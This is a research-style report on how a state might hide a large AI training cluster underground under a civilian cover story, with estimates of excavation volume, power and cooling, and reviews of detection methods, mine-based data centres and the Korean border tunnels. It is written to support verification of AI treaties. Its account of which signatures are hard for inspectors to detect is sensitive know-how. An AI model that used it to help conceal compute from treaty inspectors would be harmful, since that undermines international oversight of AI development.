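# Civil megaprojects as cover stories for covert excavation

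## What a hidden AI cluster would have to dig, and what a cover story must explain

Large underground construction is hard to hide. Crews need an opening, either a shaft or a *portal* (the surface mouth of a horizontal tunnel, or adit). They work for months or years, and they have to put the *spoil*, the rock and soil they remove, somewhere. A state can still try to hide the purpose of the work with a *cover story*, a false or incomplete civilian explanation for construction that outsiders can see. It might say that it is building a mine, a metro line, a hydropower station or a civilian shelter. Some cover stories are partly true, because a *dual-use excavation* serves both a civilian purpose and a military or secret one, declared or not. Foreign governments and inspectors have had to judge such explanations for suspected nuclear, chemical and military sites in North Korea, Libya, Russia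 and Iran.

AI data centres may add a new kind of site to that list. Several groups have proposed international agreements to limit the development of the most capable AI systems, mostly by controlling the specialised chips used to train them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. Four set a hard ceiling on the computation that may go into one training run, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that training typically uses. At full speed, 100,000 of them would pass 10²⁵ operations in a little over a day and 10²⁷ in about four months, though real runs are slower. A party that hid one such cluster could break the agreement even if every site it had declared passed inspection.

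Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors would have to check that known data centres do what their owners report, and also establish that no party has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. For hidden sites, they suggest whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, but call the effectiveness of all three unclear. They list satellite images only as a less robust supplement.

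Koopmanschap and Barten argue that enforcement would break down first in the search for hidden sites. If the parties track every new chip from the factory, they need to search successfully only once, at the start, for chips already in circulation. Outside researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in existence to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace much of the rest and leave something like a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster, ten times the 100,000 chips in the example above. This first search would also cover any site a state dug before signing, which analysts might have to judge from old images of the construction.

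### Why a state might go underground

Underground is probably not the easiest place to hide an AI cluster. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined the seabed and found that power and cooling were manageable there, but maintenance was an obstacle. Technicians at a large training cluster constantly reseat network plugs, clean fibre ends and replace failed parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model for 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Nobody can do that work inside a sealed pod on the sea floor. Technicians can walk up to the racks in a mine or a purpose-dug hall, so Teague and colleagues consider underground sites, with construction "disguised as civil or mining activity", a likelier route for evasion. They consider it easier still to disguise a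 data centre as an ordinary industrial building.

That ranking deserves moderate weight because the paper's calculations all concern the sea. It compares the sea with sites on land in a single paragraph of its conclusion, which gives no figures for rock, cost or time.

For surface sites the evidence is firmer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s. They rely on a classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which found every facility above 10 MW in its sample. It missed four smaller ones, the largest 3.2 MW. These buildings are recognisable mainly by cooling equipment out of proportion to their size. These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state does try, Koopmanschap and Barten write, hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 *H100-equivalents* (computing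 power measured in H100 chips) "cannot be ruled out", although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They admit that the 10 MW threshold rests on one analysis and that they have barely investigated active concealment.

The literature has even less on searching the ground itself. Of the eight proposals, only *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists geophysical sensing. Intelligence agencies already use such methods to find underground construction, and Scher and Thiergart would use them to look for secret data centres, but they caution that the methods alone may not distinguish a data centre from other underground works. An analyst might therefore know that a hall exists but have only the host's word for its contents.

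### How much rock

How plausible a cover story is depends first on the size of the excavation. Its volume follows from figures in the verification papers and two assumptions.

1. Take 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of one H100, and gives 100,000 as the capacity of the leading data centres in mid-2024.
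2. Koopmanschap and Barten, again following Clymer, put a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents on about 2,000 square metres. Ten times that is 20,000 square metres, a little under three football pitches.
3. Assume halls 10 metres high, which leaves room above the racks for pipes, cables and air ducts. That makes 200,000 cubic metres.
4. Assume that everything else multiplies this by two to three: transformers, pumps and cooling plant, ventilation shafts, access tunnels. The pillars of rock that must stay standing between halls add no volume themselves, but they lengthen the tunnels that connect the halls.

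The result is 400,000 to 600,000 cubic metres, or about 500,000 as a working figure. A tunnel 10 metres in diameter and 6.4 kilometres long has a volume of about 500,000 cubic metres.

Estimates of the power supply vary more. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of 10 MW per 10,000 chips gives 100 MW. Scher and Thiergart estimate about 130 MW from Nvidia's data sheet for a complete server. Teague and colleagues estimate 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. This report uses the highest power estimate, so its *reference cluster* for comparison with civil projects has 100,000 H100-equivalents, draws about 150 MW and needs about 500,000 cubic metres of excavated rock.

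The volume estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Its floor-space figure comes from a facility that uses 10 MW per 10,000 chips and already fits 5 kilowatts onto each square metre. If floor space grows with power instead of with the number of chips, the reference cluster needs 30,000 square metres and 600,000 to 900,000 cubic metres. Newer chips could reduce the volume. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, holds 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW for the third quarter of 2028, which would cut power per H100-equivalent from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. At 0.44 kilowatts, the reference cluster would draw about 44 MW and, if volume grows with power, would fit into some 150,000 cubic metres.

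A state that wanted to keep up with the leading developers would need a far larger cluster. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years of its writing, if the trend holds. Even at the efficiency projected for Omaha in 2028, that would take about 1.1 GW. Scaling the reference cluster's volume by power gives about 3.3 million cubic metres of excavation for a 1 GW site, or 42 kilometres of the same 10-metre tunnel. This figure carries all the uncertainty of the reference estimate, and a large site might share access tunnels and plant more efficiently than a small one.

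A cheating state might also spread its chips across many small sites instead of building one big one. Scher and Thiergart expect developers to learn to train a model across many data centres at a tolerable penalty, and they describe replacing one site of 100,000 chips with 20 sites of 5,000 chips, each drawing about 6 MW. By the same arithmetic, each small site would require excavating about 25,000 cubic metres of rock, which a state would hardly need a megaproject to explain. The possibility of distributed training is one of their reasons for telling governments to track chips first and data centres second. Large civil projects matter as cover for a state that cannot accept the penalties of distributed training or wants everything at one guarded site.

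### Finding a site and knowing what it is for

In the 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, for better ways to study underground facilities. *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999), the resulting report, separates *detection*, which establishes that a site exists, from *characterisation*, which establishes what it is like and what it does. Satellites and aircraft help with detection and can record surface activity, but they do not readily reveal a site's function, which may be very difficult to determine once construction has ended. The scientists doubted that anyone without detailed plans or human sources would learn more about a closed site than its rough size, shape and purpose.

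They rated ten groups of methods. "Covert" means that the host need not notice the measurement.

| Method | What it can show | Working distance | Covert? | Outlook in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and change detection | Portals, shape | Aircraft or satellite | Yes | Promising |
| Power-line monitoring | Current and voltage of machinery | About 100 m | Yes | Promising |
| Spectroscopy | Effluents, nuclear materials | Aircraft or satellite | Yes | Promising |
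| Vibration sensing | Presence and location of machines | Laser: aircraft or satellite; ground sensor: up to 1 km | Yes | Promising |
| Chemical and biological sensors | Chemical and biological traces | On site only | Maybe | Promising |
| Passive electromagnetic sensing | Location of machinery | About 1 km | Yes | Uncertain |
| Passive seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | Yes | Uncertain |
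| Active seismic imaging | Size, shape | About 100 m | No | Uncertain |
| Electromagnetic induction | Size, shape | On site only | Maybe | Not promising |
| Gravity gradiometry | Size, shape | About 100 m | Maybe | Uncertain |

Some of these ratings are surely out of date after 27 years, but each method is still suited to the same kind of evidence, which is a problem for anyone looking for a data centre. Spectroscopy and chemical sensors identify a weapons plant by the substances it leaks, such as solvents, nerve-agent precursors or uranium compounds, whereas a data centre gives off mainly heat. The methods that measure size and shape cannot distinguish a hall for computers from one for turbines or grain.

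Gravity gradiometry, which records how the pull of gravity changes from point to point, can detect a void but not show what it is for. Happer and colleagues calculated that an instrument 100 metres above the ground could detect a tunnel 10 metres wide at a depth of 45 metres. The same formula gives a maximum distance of about 230 metres between the instrument and a hall 20 metres wide and 10 metres high. In theory, then, a low-flying aircraft could detect the halls of the reference cluster unless they lie deep.

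Two methods in the table can help show what the machinery is doing. A small sensor on a power line records how much current a site draws and when, and distortions in the waveform give clues to the kind of equipment in use. Vibration sensing can pick out fans, pumps and generators, many of which have recognisable frequencies, but it works far better during digging. In one test, instruments on the surface clearly registered a 1 MW tunnel-boring machine working 50 metres below. The scientists expected much weaker signals from the fans and lifts of a finished site. They also calculated that an observer near the ground 3 kilometres away, using a 6-centimetre lens, could see the shimmer of warm air from a vent against a distant background. The effect is almost invisible from above.

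Radar satellites can measure how the surface sinks over a new tunnel, again mostly under favourable conditions. At Willington Quay in England, the ground above a 4.25-metre-wide tunnel in clay, only 13 metres down, sank by 2.2 centimetres in 23 days and by 8 centimetres in 504 days. Happer and colleagues describe this effect for shallow works in soil. Deep halls in hard rock should make the surface sink much less.

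They advised combining sources because no single piece of information is unambiguous, and they found the phrase "no silver bullets" in almost every study of the subject. They drew the same lesson from the search for tunnels under the Korean border, where investigators had learned more from defectors than from instruments. They also urged agencies to collect baseline images of suspect areas as early as possible, so that later changes would stand out.

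### What the cover has to account for

A civilian cover story for the reference cluster would have to account for the digging, the spoil, the fit-out and the years of operation.

The declared project has to be large enough to account for the digging, in a sensible place, and roughly the right shape. Shape matters because Teague and colleagues note that copper links between racks work up to about 3 metres and the usual optical ones up to about 50, so builders want the racks close together. In a tunnel with a floor 8 metres wide, 20,000 square metres of floor space would stretch for 2.5 kilometres. Engineers can buy optics with a longer reach, so a long, thin data centre is possible, but a more natural layout is a compact group of *caverns*, underground halls much wider and higher than a transport tunnel. A plan that shows only narrow tunnels would not explain caverns, whatever the total volume.

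The excavated rock, or spoil, remains after the digging ends. As a rule of thumb, broken rock takes up about 50 per cent more space than solid rock, so excavating 500,000 cubic metres would leave about 750,000 on the surface. Piled 10 metres high, that would cover 7.5 hectares. Moving it in 30-tonne trucks would take about 45,000 loads, or 75 every working day for two years. Analysts can estimate the volume of a heap from overhead images and compare it with what the declared project should have produced, though the comparison is only as reliable as the declared figure and the estimate of the heap. The extra rock would stand out beside a railway tunnel that should yield 300,000 cubic metres. At a mine or dam that moves ten million, it would add only 5 per cent, which is well within the uncertainty of most such estimates.

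During the fit-out, crews would bring in transformers, switchgear, pumps, pipework and, at the usual eight chips to a server, about 12,500 servers. Some of this equipment would look normal in any large underground works, but a 150 MW power supply would not unless the declared purpose needed one. Scher and Thiergart note that the power need not come from the grid, since naval reactors deliver tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and they think it feasible, though far from trivial, for a state to set up hundreds of megawatts covertly. Whatever the power source, the site would still have to get rid of the heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names cooling equipment, backup generators and substations as the features that distinguish AI data centres in satellite images, and a buried site has to put at least some of that equipment on the surface or find a substitute.

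Official accounts of the building work are weak evidence at this stage, even where nobody has a motive to deceive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared announcements with images for two openly built sites, Khazna's data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found that the announcements did not match the images. An inspector should therefore expect some discrepancies in an honest project too.

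The cover story must hold for longest while the cluster is running. At 150 MW around the clock, the reference cluster uses 1.3 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as 140,000 American homes. Technicians come and go in shifts. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, Meta's failure rate implies one every half hour at 100,000 chips, and each repair needs people and often spare parts. Many civil projects stop providing cover at this stage, because once a shelter or road tunnel is complete, the construction crews leave and the remaining electrical load is lighting, pumps and ventilation. A working mine can account for heavy power use and daily traffic for decades.

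Most large sites use less electricity at night than by day, but a data centre's use hardly drops. This *flat load* is the most persistent sign of a data centre, but it is ambiguous. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night, and so do cryptocurrency mines, of which Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 in the United States with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. The load becomes informative when it is at the end of a tunnel whose declared purpose needs little power, because an inspector can then ask the host what the power is for. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include *challenge inspections*, visits to a suspect site that one party may demand of another. A host could refuse, but Baker and colleagues note that a refusal could itself count as a sign of a violation, as it can in nuclear non-proliferation.

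## Data centres already built in mines and mountains

Companies have run data centres in old mines, caves and military shelters for years. Most of them sell space to customers, so they publish floor areas, power figures and photographs. We can use these details to check the size of the reference cluster, which is based on figures for surface buildings. Two especially useful examples are Lefdal, in a disused mine in western Norway, and Gui'an, where the Chinese internet company Tencent dug part of its site into a hill.

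### Lefdal: a disused mine beside a fjord

Lefdal's miners extracted olivine, a green mineral used in metalworking. The data centre opened in 2017, about 700 metres inside the mountain and 60 metres below sea level, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), a feature based on a visit. Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine*, a directory entry, lists six levels with 75 chambers and 120,000 square metres of floor. A spiral road 1,300 metres long, 14 metres wide and 8.5 metres high connects the levels. On each level, a central "avenue" leads to the chambers, or "streets", which average 100 metres deep. The roof is 19 metres high according to Data Center Map's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter*, but 16 metres according to Data Centre Solutions' *Intelligent industrialisation of the data centre*.

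The computers are on Level 3, where 14 streets branch off a 300-metre avenue. The operator builds separate data halls inside the chambers, each with up to three storeys and 10 to 15 MW of capacity. Each floor is 12 metres wide and 4 metres high, with 400 to 700 square metres of rack space, according to *Lefdal Mine Data Centers The Norwegian Solution* (Andersson, 2026), a slide deck by the operator's chief commercial officer.

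Fjord water at about 8°C passes through heat exchangers, where it chills a separate loop of fresh water that cools the halls. Level 3 has 12 exchangers of 7.5 MW each, enough to remove 90 MW of heat. Because part of the mine lies below sea level, the operator can bring in seawater without high-capacity pumps, as MacSurfer's *The abandoned mine that's being transformed into a datacenter* explains. The operator guarantees a power usage effectiveness (PUE, total power divided by the power that reaches the computers) of 1.15, so cooling and other overheads add at most 15 per cent to the computers' power use.

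In 2023 the operator connected the Lefdal mine to the regional 132-kilovolt network, which raised the available power from 20 to 80 MW. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* reports that the operator put the transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones. The last stretch of the grid connection can already carry 200 MW. The operator plans to use 80 MW on Level 3 and 120 MW on Level 2, and hopes to add another 200 MW on Level 4.

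Actual use is much lower. 3i Infrastructure (2026), an investment company that was buying a majority stake, reported in March 2026 that 37 MW was in operation and 43 MW of contracted capacity was under construction, with one of the six levels in use. Three months earlier, BeBeez had reported 80 MW in use, probably by adding operating capacity to capacity under construction. The buyer's figures are more reliable because they separate the two. Growth has also been slow. Electronic Design's *Mining for Data?* (2018) described a first stage of 300 server containers with up to 45 MW of cooling, and eight years later the running load is still below that. Andersson told Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* that power supply limited growth more than space did.

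### Gui'an: tunnels dug for servers

Tencent's Qixing ("Seven Star") data centre is in Gui'an New Area, in Guizhou province in southern China. DatacenterDynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou* describes a 51-hectare site with more than 30,000 square metres of tunnels inside a hill 100 metres high. Tencent combined new excavation with natural caves and reportedly designed the complex to the highest civil air defence standards. State television broadcast footage of the construction, which showed five entrances on one side of the hill, each about 15 metres high and divided into two floors, according to the South China Morning Post.

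Most of the servers are outside the hill. China Daily's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023), an article by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the centre has room for 300,000 servers, about 50,000 of them in the five tunnels, where Tencent keeps its most important data. It also claims that from a distance the centre looks no different from natural mountain caves. Restored vegetation may well hide the tunnels, but the claim is hard to square with a campus that has room for another 250,000 servers.

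Tencent has not published a power figure for the tunnels, but Tencent Cloud describes a standard campus design of 160 MW. If Gui'an follows that design and every server draws the same power, the tunnels would use about 27 MW. This is a rough guess, partly because the tunnels may hold storage servers that draw less. Baxtel's *Tencent* lists a PUE of 1.1. That leaves little power for refrigeration, so outside air or water probably carries away most of the heat.

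According to Shine's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou*, the tunnels run day to day without staff, and Tencent guards them with facial recognition and security robots. Running without staff may be practical for storing data, but it would not work for a large training cluster, where technicians may have to deal with a failure every half hour.

### Cubic metres per megawatt

Neither operator publishes an excavated volume, but it can be estimated from the dimensions. Lefdal has 120,000 square metres divided among 75 chambers, or 1,600 square metres each. At an average depth of 100 metres, a chamber is about 16 metres wide, which leaves room for a 12-metre data hall and a passage beside it. With the roof at 16 to 19 metres, each chamber has a volume of about 26,000 to 30,000 cubic metres.

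The estimate for all of Level 3 multiplies that figure by 14 and adds the avenue, assuming the avenue has the same cross-section as the spiral road. The spiral road adds about 155,000 cubic metres, though it serves all the levels. For Gui'an, the main uncertainty is whether the 30,000 square metres include both floors. Tunnels 15 metres high would have a volume of about 225,000 cubic metres if they do and 450,000 if they don't. Some of that space was natural cave, so Tencent dug less.

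| Space | Volume (m³) | Power (MW) | m³ per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Lefdal chamber with one data hall | 26,000–30,000 | 10–15 | 1,700–3,000 |
| Lefdal Level 3, chambers and avenue | 394,000–461,000 | 80 (planned) | 4,900–5,800 |
| Lefdal Level 3 with the spiral road | 549,000–616,000 | 80 (planned) | 6,900–7,700 |
| Gui'an tunnels | 225,000–450,000 | about 27 (guess) | 8,000–17,000 |
| Reference cluster | 500,000 | 150 | 3,300 |

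The reference cluster is therefore more tightly packed than either site as a whole, but less tightly packed than a single Lefdal chamber that holds a data hall. Most of the difference comes from how the operators use the space. Lefdal's 80 MW would fill only five to eight chambers at 10 to 15 MW each, and Level 3 has 14. A three-storey hall also fills only about half of a chamber's cross-section, because miners cut the chambers to extract ore. Gui'an's tunnels hold ordinary cloud servers, which draw far less power per square metre than AI racks.

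A state that dug halls specifically for AI could pack them more tightly than Lefdal, so 500,000 cubic metres remains a reasonable working figure. If the state copied Level 3, with a similar access road, 150 MW would need 0.9 to 1 million cubic metres. That is about twice the reference estimate, which is within the estimate's margin of error of a factor of two or three.

Level 3 has about 22,000 square metres of floor space, close to the 20,000 of the reference cluster, and Gui'an's tunnels have more. Open commercial projects have therefore already produced underground halls of the right size. An analyst who measured such a hall would learn little about its power load, since Gui'an's tunnels might use 27 MW with cloud servers and several times that with AI racks.

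### How much AI runs underground

Lefdal's 37 MW is the largest running load that either site's operator has published. It is about a quarter of the reference cluster's 150 MW, and AI accounts for only part of it. Capacity lists a Mercedes-Benz computing cluster and a generative-AI cloud company among Lefdal's customers. Norway's national supercomputer Olivia, which opened at Lefdal in June 2025, has 304 Nvidia GPUs and draws 219 kW. *Datasenternæringen i Norge*, an overview of the Norwegian industry by the research institute Fafo, puts Lefdal among the centres that rent out space and names other sites as its examples of "AI-ready" facilities.

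When the 43 MW under construction is finished, Lefdal will have 80 MW, a little over half of the reference cluster's power. Epoch AI estimates that a surface data centre run by the Norwegian company Bulk holds about 51,000 H100-equivalents on 42 MW. At that ratio, Lefdal's existing 37 MW could support about 45,000 and the full 80 MW about 97,000, almost the reference cluster's 100,000. Lefdal will not hold that many, because its customers also run storage and conventional supercomputing. Even so, one level of the mine could soon have enough power, cooling and space for a cluster of that size. Nobody has yet shown that such a cluster works underground, where a single tunnel would have to serve all the repair traffic and deliveries.

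### Why operators reuse old space

Miller's industry survey, *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (2026), finds that most underground data centres occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters. The best-known in North America is in a limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania, that closed in the early 1950s. The records company Iron Mountain converted the mine into a storage site and now rents out 330,000 square feet (about 31,000 square metres) of data centre space there. The temperature stays at about 12°C all year, and a single road leads to the entrance.

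Cost is the main reason to reuse existing underground space rather than dig new space. The law firm White & Case says that underground construction is expensive, that its time and cost are notoriously hard to predict, and that contractors will accept only limited risk. Lefdal's operator says it spends only 40 to 50 per cent of what a data centre above ground would cost. That is a sales claim, but one of its lenders, UBS Asset Management, also listed low construction costs and a short time to market among the site's attractions. Newly dug bunkers have found few buyers. Jones (2025), in *Corporations dig deeper*, spoke to several companies that offer them for data centres, and none could point to a completed project.

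Cost would matter less to a government that wanted to hide a cluster. Andersson budgets 9 billion kroner to build a 100 MW AI data centre and 60 billion for two generations of hardware over ten years, so even doubling the construction cost would add little compared with the price of the chips. An old mine would appeal to such a government mainly because it leaves almost no digging to explain. By the dimensions above, Lefdal's chambers total 1.9 to 2.3 million cubic metres, about four times the volume of the reference cluster, and BeBeez reports that the vast majority of them are empty. A state that converted a similar mine would produce little new spoil, and the existing heaps would match the mine's production records because they came from real mining.

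Reusing a mine also gives analysts less time to notice the work. Lefdal's halls take 9 to 16 months to build, and customers typically move in about a year after signing. A search that relies on images of fresh excavation would miss a conversion like this. Inspectors would have to use mining records and geological maps to list the disused mines that are large enough, then look for new activity at their entrances.

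Only some old mines would be suitable for data centres. Lefdal has high, wide chambers in hard rock, a road that trucks can use, a deep fjord next to it and hydropower nearby. A narrow or flooded mine would need so much new work that reusing it would have no advantage. A working mine could also serve as a cover story for new excavation. ServerNews' *3i Infrastructure приобрела контрольный пакет норвежского подземного ЦОД Lefdal Mine Datacenter* mentions a plan for a data centre in a working mine in the Italian Alps.

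### What remains visible outside

According to the Federation of American Scientists, satellite images with a resolution of 50 centimetres show the substation, backup generators and cooling equipment of an ordinary large data centre. Lefdal has moved its transformers underground and uses the fjord instead of cooling towers. Andersson told DatacenterDynamics that no local resident had ever complained about the site, which he attributed to its hidden position.

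A data centre hidden in a mine or mountain still needs power. A 132-kilovolt line to a disused mine is hard to explain, as is a grid upgrade to 200 MW. Overhead lines and pylons show up in satellite images. Grid operators also keep records of new connections, and inspectors could request these records. A site with its own power plant would avoid this evidence but would have to hide the plant.

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. To remove 150 MW of heat with seawater that warms by 10°C, the reference cluster would need about 3.7 cubic metres of water a second, an intake and an outfall. Lefdal's operator wants to send warm water to a nearby salmon hatchery, which would reuse 20 to 25 per cent of the heat. Most of the rest would go into the fjord. An inspector could look for warm water at the outfall, although a deep fjord dilutes it quickly.

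**Ventilation.** Air is a poor substitute for cooling water at this scale. With the same 10°C of warming, 150 MW would need about 12,000 cubic metres of air a second. At 5 metres a second, the incoming air would fill about twenty tunnels the size of Lefdal's spiral road, and the outgoing air would fill another twenty. At the 27 MW guessed for Gui'an, the flow would be about 2,200 cubic metres a second, which five entrances 15 metres high might handle. An underground cluster as large as the reference cluster therefore almost certainly needs a river, lake, sea or cooling towers. With water cooling, ventilation would mainly be for people, vehicles and equipment that still heats the air, and its shafts could look like those of any mine.

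**Backup generators.** Diesel engines can run underground if they have an air supply and an exhaust that reaches the surface. The Pionen data centre, in a 1943 civil-defence bunker under Stockholm, uses engines from German submarines for backup power. A lack of visible generators is weak evidence that a site has no data centre, since a training run can restart from its last saved state after a power cut.

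**Fibre.** Data cables are thin and usually buried, so once the trench has closed over them they leave almost nothing to see.

**Traffic.** The portals would not need to look unusual either. Andersson expects AI equipment to arrive within a few years in units of 3 by 6 by 3 metres, weighing about 16 tonnes, which would fit through an ordinary road tunnel. The number of people is harder to hide. He estimates that a 100 MW AI data centre takes 4,000 to 5,000 person-years to build and then provides 170 permanent jobs. His slides promote the industry to Norwegians, so he has a reason to estimate high, but many people would still know what was inside. According to an adviser at the state company that owns Olivia, 70 per cent of Lefdal's infrastructure suppliers come from the surrounding area.

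## Tunnels explained as mines: the Korean border and Mount Yamantau

A state with no suitable old mine might start a new excavation and call it a mine. North Korea reportedly gave that explanation for a tunnel under its border with South Korea, and Russian officials gave it for a complex inside Mount Yamantau in the Urals. Soldiers from the southern side reached the Korean tunnel and could examine the rock around it, but there is no public record of a foreign inspection of Yamantau.

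### Four tunnels under the border

The armistice that stopped the Korean War in 1953 created a demilitarised zone on both sides of the line between North and South. The United Nations Command, the American-led force that had fought for the South, oversees the southern half. According to the chronology *Korea Demilitarized Zone Incidents*, defectors said that in the early 1970s Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, had ordered every army division along the zone to dig at least two tunnels into the South. Searchers found four between 1974 and 1990.

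| Tunnel | Found | Depth | Height × width | Total length | Ground | Volume (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, near Korangpo | November 1974 | 0.45 m | 1.2 × 0.9 m | 3.5 km | Soil | 3,800 |
| Second, near Cholwon | March 1975 | 50–160 m | 2 × 2 m | 3.5 km | Granite | 14,000 |
| Third, near Panmunjom | October 1978 | 75 m | 2 × 2 m | about 1.2 km | Granite | 4,900 |
| Fourth, in the eastern mountains | December 1989 | 145 m | 1.6 × 2.6 m | 2.5–3 km | Granite | 10,400–12,500 |

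The dimensions of the first two tunnels come from Korean War Educator, those of the third from United Nations Command (1979), and those of the fourth from Lavin and Rogers, in *North Korean Infiltration Tunnels and Clandestine Tunnel #4*. The volumes are length times height times width. Other accounts give somewhat different sizes for every tunnel, but none changes the order of magnitude.

A South Korean patrol found the first tunnel after seeing steam rise from the ground, which the men hoped was a hot spring. Vesecky, Nierenberg and Despain (1980) add in *Tunnel Detection*, a report for the JASON group, that the vegetation above the tunnel varied along a straight line. A North Korean guard post fired on the patrol. A lunchbox inside the tunnel was still warm. Five days later an explosive device killed an American naval officer and a South Korean marine major who were investigating the site.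 Reuters (1974) filmed soldiers riding through the tunnel on a rail trolley.

The second tunnel took much longer to find. Troops in the zone had felt tremors since November 1973, and instruments had recorded a large number of explosions. Then a North Korean engineer defected and gave the approximate locations of two tunnels, according to the Korea Times. South Korean scientists compared the noise of blasting and drilling at several points to narrow the search area. Crews then planned 69 boreholes, each 7.5 centimetres wide and 100 metres deep, along a 225-metre strip across the suspected route. If the holes were evenly spaced, they were 3.3 metres apart, which left about a one-in-three chance of missing a tunnel 2.2 metres wide.

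Accounts differ on who drilled into the second tunnel and when. Vesecky and colleagues report that one of the first 44 holes broke through in December 1974 and lost 6,000 litres of drilling fluid into the void. The U.S. Army says that all 69 holes missed, and that American drillers struck the tunnel in March 1975 after twelve days. The March date fits when the United Nations Command announced the discovery. But the Army's history gives the second tunnel the dimensions of the first, so it may be unreliable on other details.

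A defector also pointed searchers towards the third tunnel, near the truce village of Panmunjom. They struggled to find it because the landmarks looked different from the southern side. On 10 June 1978 an underground explosion registered in an old borehole and water gushed out, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Underground movement*. South Korean and American crews took four more months to dig a tunnel that met the North Korean one.

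Instruments seem to have contributed most to finding the fourth tunnel. Lavin and Rogers describe geophysicists using seismographs at depths of 100 to 500 feet (30 to 150 metres), parallel to the faults that cut the ridge. The tunnel lay near the deeper end of that range. Allied crews found it on 24 December 1989 and broke into it in March 1990.

The four tunnels total about 35,000 cubic metres, 7 per cent of the volume of the reference cluster. Lavin and Rogers estimate that the diggers of the fourth tunnel advanced about 4 metres a day, or 17 cubic metres of rock. At that pace a single crew would need about 80 years to dig the reference cluster. The builders of a hidden cluster would have to work many wide faces at once, so the construction of a data centre would be easier to notice than these tunnels were to find.

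### The coal explanation

North Korea did not mention coal in its recorded answers from the time. After the second tunnel, its representatives denied any knowledge of it and suggested that the South had dug it. After the third, the United Nations Command invited the senior North Korean officer on the armistice commission to inspect it. He refused, and also rejected a joint team of observers. North Korea had refused the last 77 such investigations the Command had proposed. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reports that North Korea denied any role in the first three tunnels.

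The coal claim appears in later, popular accounts. The National Interest's *FACT* and Atlas Obscura write that North Korea first denied the third tunnel and then called it a coal mine. Atlas Obscura adds that the North Koreans rubbed coal dust on the walls. The Southeast Missourian mentions charcoal on the walls but reports that Pyongyang always denied building the tunnel. Explosives also blacken rock, so the marks may not have been a disguise. The United Nations Command's report on the discovery doesn't mention coal, although the Command had good reason to publicize a weak excuse. The third tunnel is now a tourist site, and people may have embellished the story in retelling it.

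If North Korea did make the claim, the type of rock was enough to refute it. Coal forms from buried plants and lies in beds within sedimentary rock. Granite forms when molten rock cools underground, so it contains no coal seams. The United Nations Command described the third tunnel as running through solid granite. The second also runs through granite, and crews there could examine drill cores as well as the walls.

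Signs at the third tunnel say that coal is geologically unlikely in the area, which is a slight overstatement. *韓国の石炭資源*, a Japanese survey of South Korean coal by 藤井 and 朴, reports that most of it lies in a belt running from the north-east of the country to the south-west, but that small and mostly poor beds also exist in Gyeonggi, the province where the third tunnel comes out. A regional map alone would have left North Korea some room to argue that the tunnel was a coal mine, but the granite in the tunnel walls rules that out.

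The layout was also wrong for a mine. The United Nations Command thought the entrance lay behind a North Korean guard post inside the demilitarised zone, about 800 metres north of the border, and the Southeast Missourian describes drill marks that run from north to south. The tunnels' appearance alone would have been poor evidence of their purpose, because miners and soldiers both drill and blast. Vesecky and colleagues described the rough walls and roof of the second tunnel as typical of mining tunnels.

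North Korea changed its position with the fourth tunnel and did not claim to have been mining. In a loudspeaker broadcast in March 1990, it admitted for the first time that it had dug a tunnel, and said the purpose was to "facilitate peaceful reunification".

The builders of these tunnels relied on secrecy, and any mining explanation came only after the other side had found the tunnels. The cases are therefore useful for learning how to test such an explanation, but they provide little evidence of how well a declared mine would protect a secret project. Real mines made the search harder. Vesecky and colleagues note that several thousand explosions occurred near the zone each month, from artillery practice, fortification work and civilian mining.

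### How the searchers succeeded, and how often they did not

Happer and colleagues attributed the discovery of the Korean tunnels mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and lucky breaks. Hundreds of American and South Korean soldiers had searched for tunnels using aerial photographs, a fleet of drilling rigs, seismic listening and sensors lowered into boreholes. Drilling and geophysics mostly helped pinpoint a tunnel after a defector had given its rough position.

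The North Koreans had also masked the seismic signals of their blasting with artillery practice nearby, so a listener could not easily tell the two apart. Happer and colleagues concluded that underground structures are very hard to find even with access to the ground above them, especially below about 30 metres. The halls of a hidden cluster could easily lie deeper than that.

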